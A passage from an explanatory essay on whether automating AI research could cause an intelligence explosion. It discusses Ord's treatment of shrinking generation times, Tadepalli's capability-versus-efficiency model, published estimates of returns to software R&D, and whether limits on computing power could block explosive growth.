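Including the delay greatly changes the mathematics. Suppose each generation takes a year and squares the ability of the last, taking it from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Ability eventually outgrows any exponential curve, but it is still finite on any given date. Ord shows that ability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. Ability must also keep rising past every limit, though adding just one point per generation would be enough.

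If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations take two years in total. Shrinking generation times don't always have a finite total, however. If the generations take a year, then a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. This is the same series that Yampolskiy used against Walsh.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the second kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then AI programs take over designing them. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The ones after that take six months, then three, and so on. However many doublings there are, they all finish within four years.

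This process wouldn't stop just because new ideas get harder to find. Historically, each doubling of chip density took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the researchers also double in speed each time, each doubling takes 1.14/2, or 0.57 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 4.7 years instead of four. The main obstacle is building chip factories, which doesn't go twice as fast just because the designers think twice as fast.

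Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adds that if everyone inside a computer simulation sped up equally, they wouldn't notice any change, but an outside observer would see them get more done each year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to nothing. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can rewrite in seconds the program that manages its work, but such rewrites soon stop producing improvements if the model itself stays the same. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines took over research and shortened generation times, continue exponentially at machine speed once those times could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

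Growth can still be fast if each generation takes some minimum time. If every generation doubled ability and took a month, ability would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord also warns that speeding up human research tenfold would compress a decade of progress into each year, which could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose there are *A* AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log(*A*) because they learn from one another. *A* then grows at a rate of *A* log(*A*). Starting from 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and $10^{20}$ after three, but it is finite at every point in time.

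This makes it hard to recognise an explosion from data. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would outgrow every exponential but never become infinite. We can't infer what happens later from a finite amount of data unless we already know the form of the equation. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 therefore can't show by itself that an explosion has begun.

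### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models treat quantity and quality as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and separates quantity from quality in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

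In Tadepalli's model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, and extra improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other.

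If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks. The condition is

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1,$$

where *η* is how quickly efficiency rises as technology improves, *μ* is how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, and *σ* is how easily one research task can substitute for another.

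How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and has unlimited computing power. If no task can substitute for another, research can go at most ten times faster, as in Aghion's example of a process with one part that can't speed up. With Tadepalli's main estimate for *σ*, 0.61, it can go at most about 370 times faster.

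Tadepalli estimates both sides of the condition from recent data. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of total research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which gives a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, which gives a ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold.

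The estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. That figure depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases.

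The capability estimate is less secure than it looks because it assumes that an AI that can do a two-hour task can also do every shorter research task. Some short tasks, such as judging which of two ideas is more promising, may be among the last that AI masters. The model could also underestimate progress, because it counts superhuman research judgement only as extra efficiency. Such judgement might lead to discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make.

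### Estimates of the returns

Most published estimates give the ratio *λ/β* rather than the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, but researchers call both *r*. Each is above 1 exactly when *λ* is larger than *β*, but their values can differ. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

The ratio is how many times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the nicknames "foom" for a ratio above 1 and "fizzle" for a ratio below it. Tadepalli compares several estimates:

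| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The chess figure comes from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and the first computer vision figure comes from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. The other two come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect. Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1.

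All these figures come from a time when computing power was growing rapidly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a software improvement that helps far more in large training runs than in small ones. If computing power stopped growing, *r* could be lower than the historical figures suggest.

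Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If we counted only that remainder, the efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. That would be too pessimistic, because a company whose computing power stopped growing could still discover methods that work well with the large amount it already has.

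Progress could also surge when AI first takes over research, even if the ratio is below 1. Davidson and Houlden simulated this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, holding computing power constant. They concluded that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as before and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a major new approach. The paper's summary on the Alignment Forum puts the initial speed-up in software progress at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. It gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least for a while.

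### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A bakery with one oven can't bake a thousand times as much bread by hiring a thousand times as many bakers, and a shortage of computing power might limit AI research in the same way. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit because it includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examine the problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their answer depends on how easily researchers' thinking can substitute for computing power, which they also measure with a number called *σ*. In terms of *λ* and *β*, their conditions for explosive growth with fixed computing power are:

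| Substitution between thinking and computing power | Condition |
|---|---|
| Easy (*σ* above 1) | *λ* is larger than *β* |
| Intermediate (*σ* equal to 1) | a fraction of *λ* is larger than *β* |
| Difficult (*σ* below 1) | *β* is below zero |

The first condition is the same as in the growth equation. The last is far stricter, because *β* is below zero only if ideas get *easier* to find as research goes on. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. But in chips and crops, ideas have become harder to find, so if substitution is difficult, this model practically rules out an explosion from software alone.

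We can't tell from the data which row applies. According to Tadepalli, estimates of this kind of substitution range from none to easy. These estimates also cover small changes in the balance between people and computers, whereas an explosion would mean a vast increase in thinking with the same number of chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around the bottleneck. Researchers could learn to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, turn to methods that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a test that once took a thousand chips now takes ten, the same computers can run a hundred times as many tests. But this helps less if researchers need to test their ideas on the largest models, because those tend to grow until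 they use all the available computing power.

Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments makes sense because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so past data can't separate their effects. A company could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. If a team with a tenth of the chips did nearly as well, computing power would look like a much less serious bottleneck.
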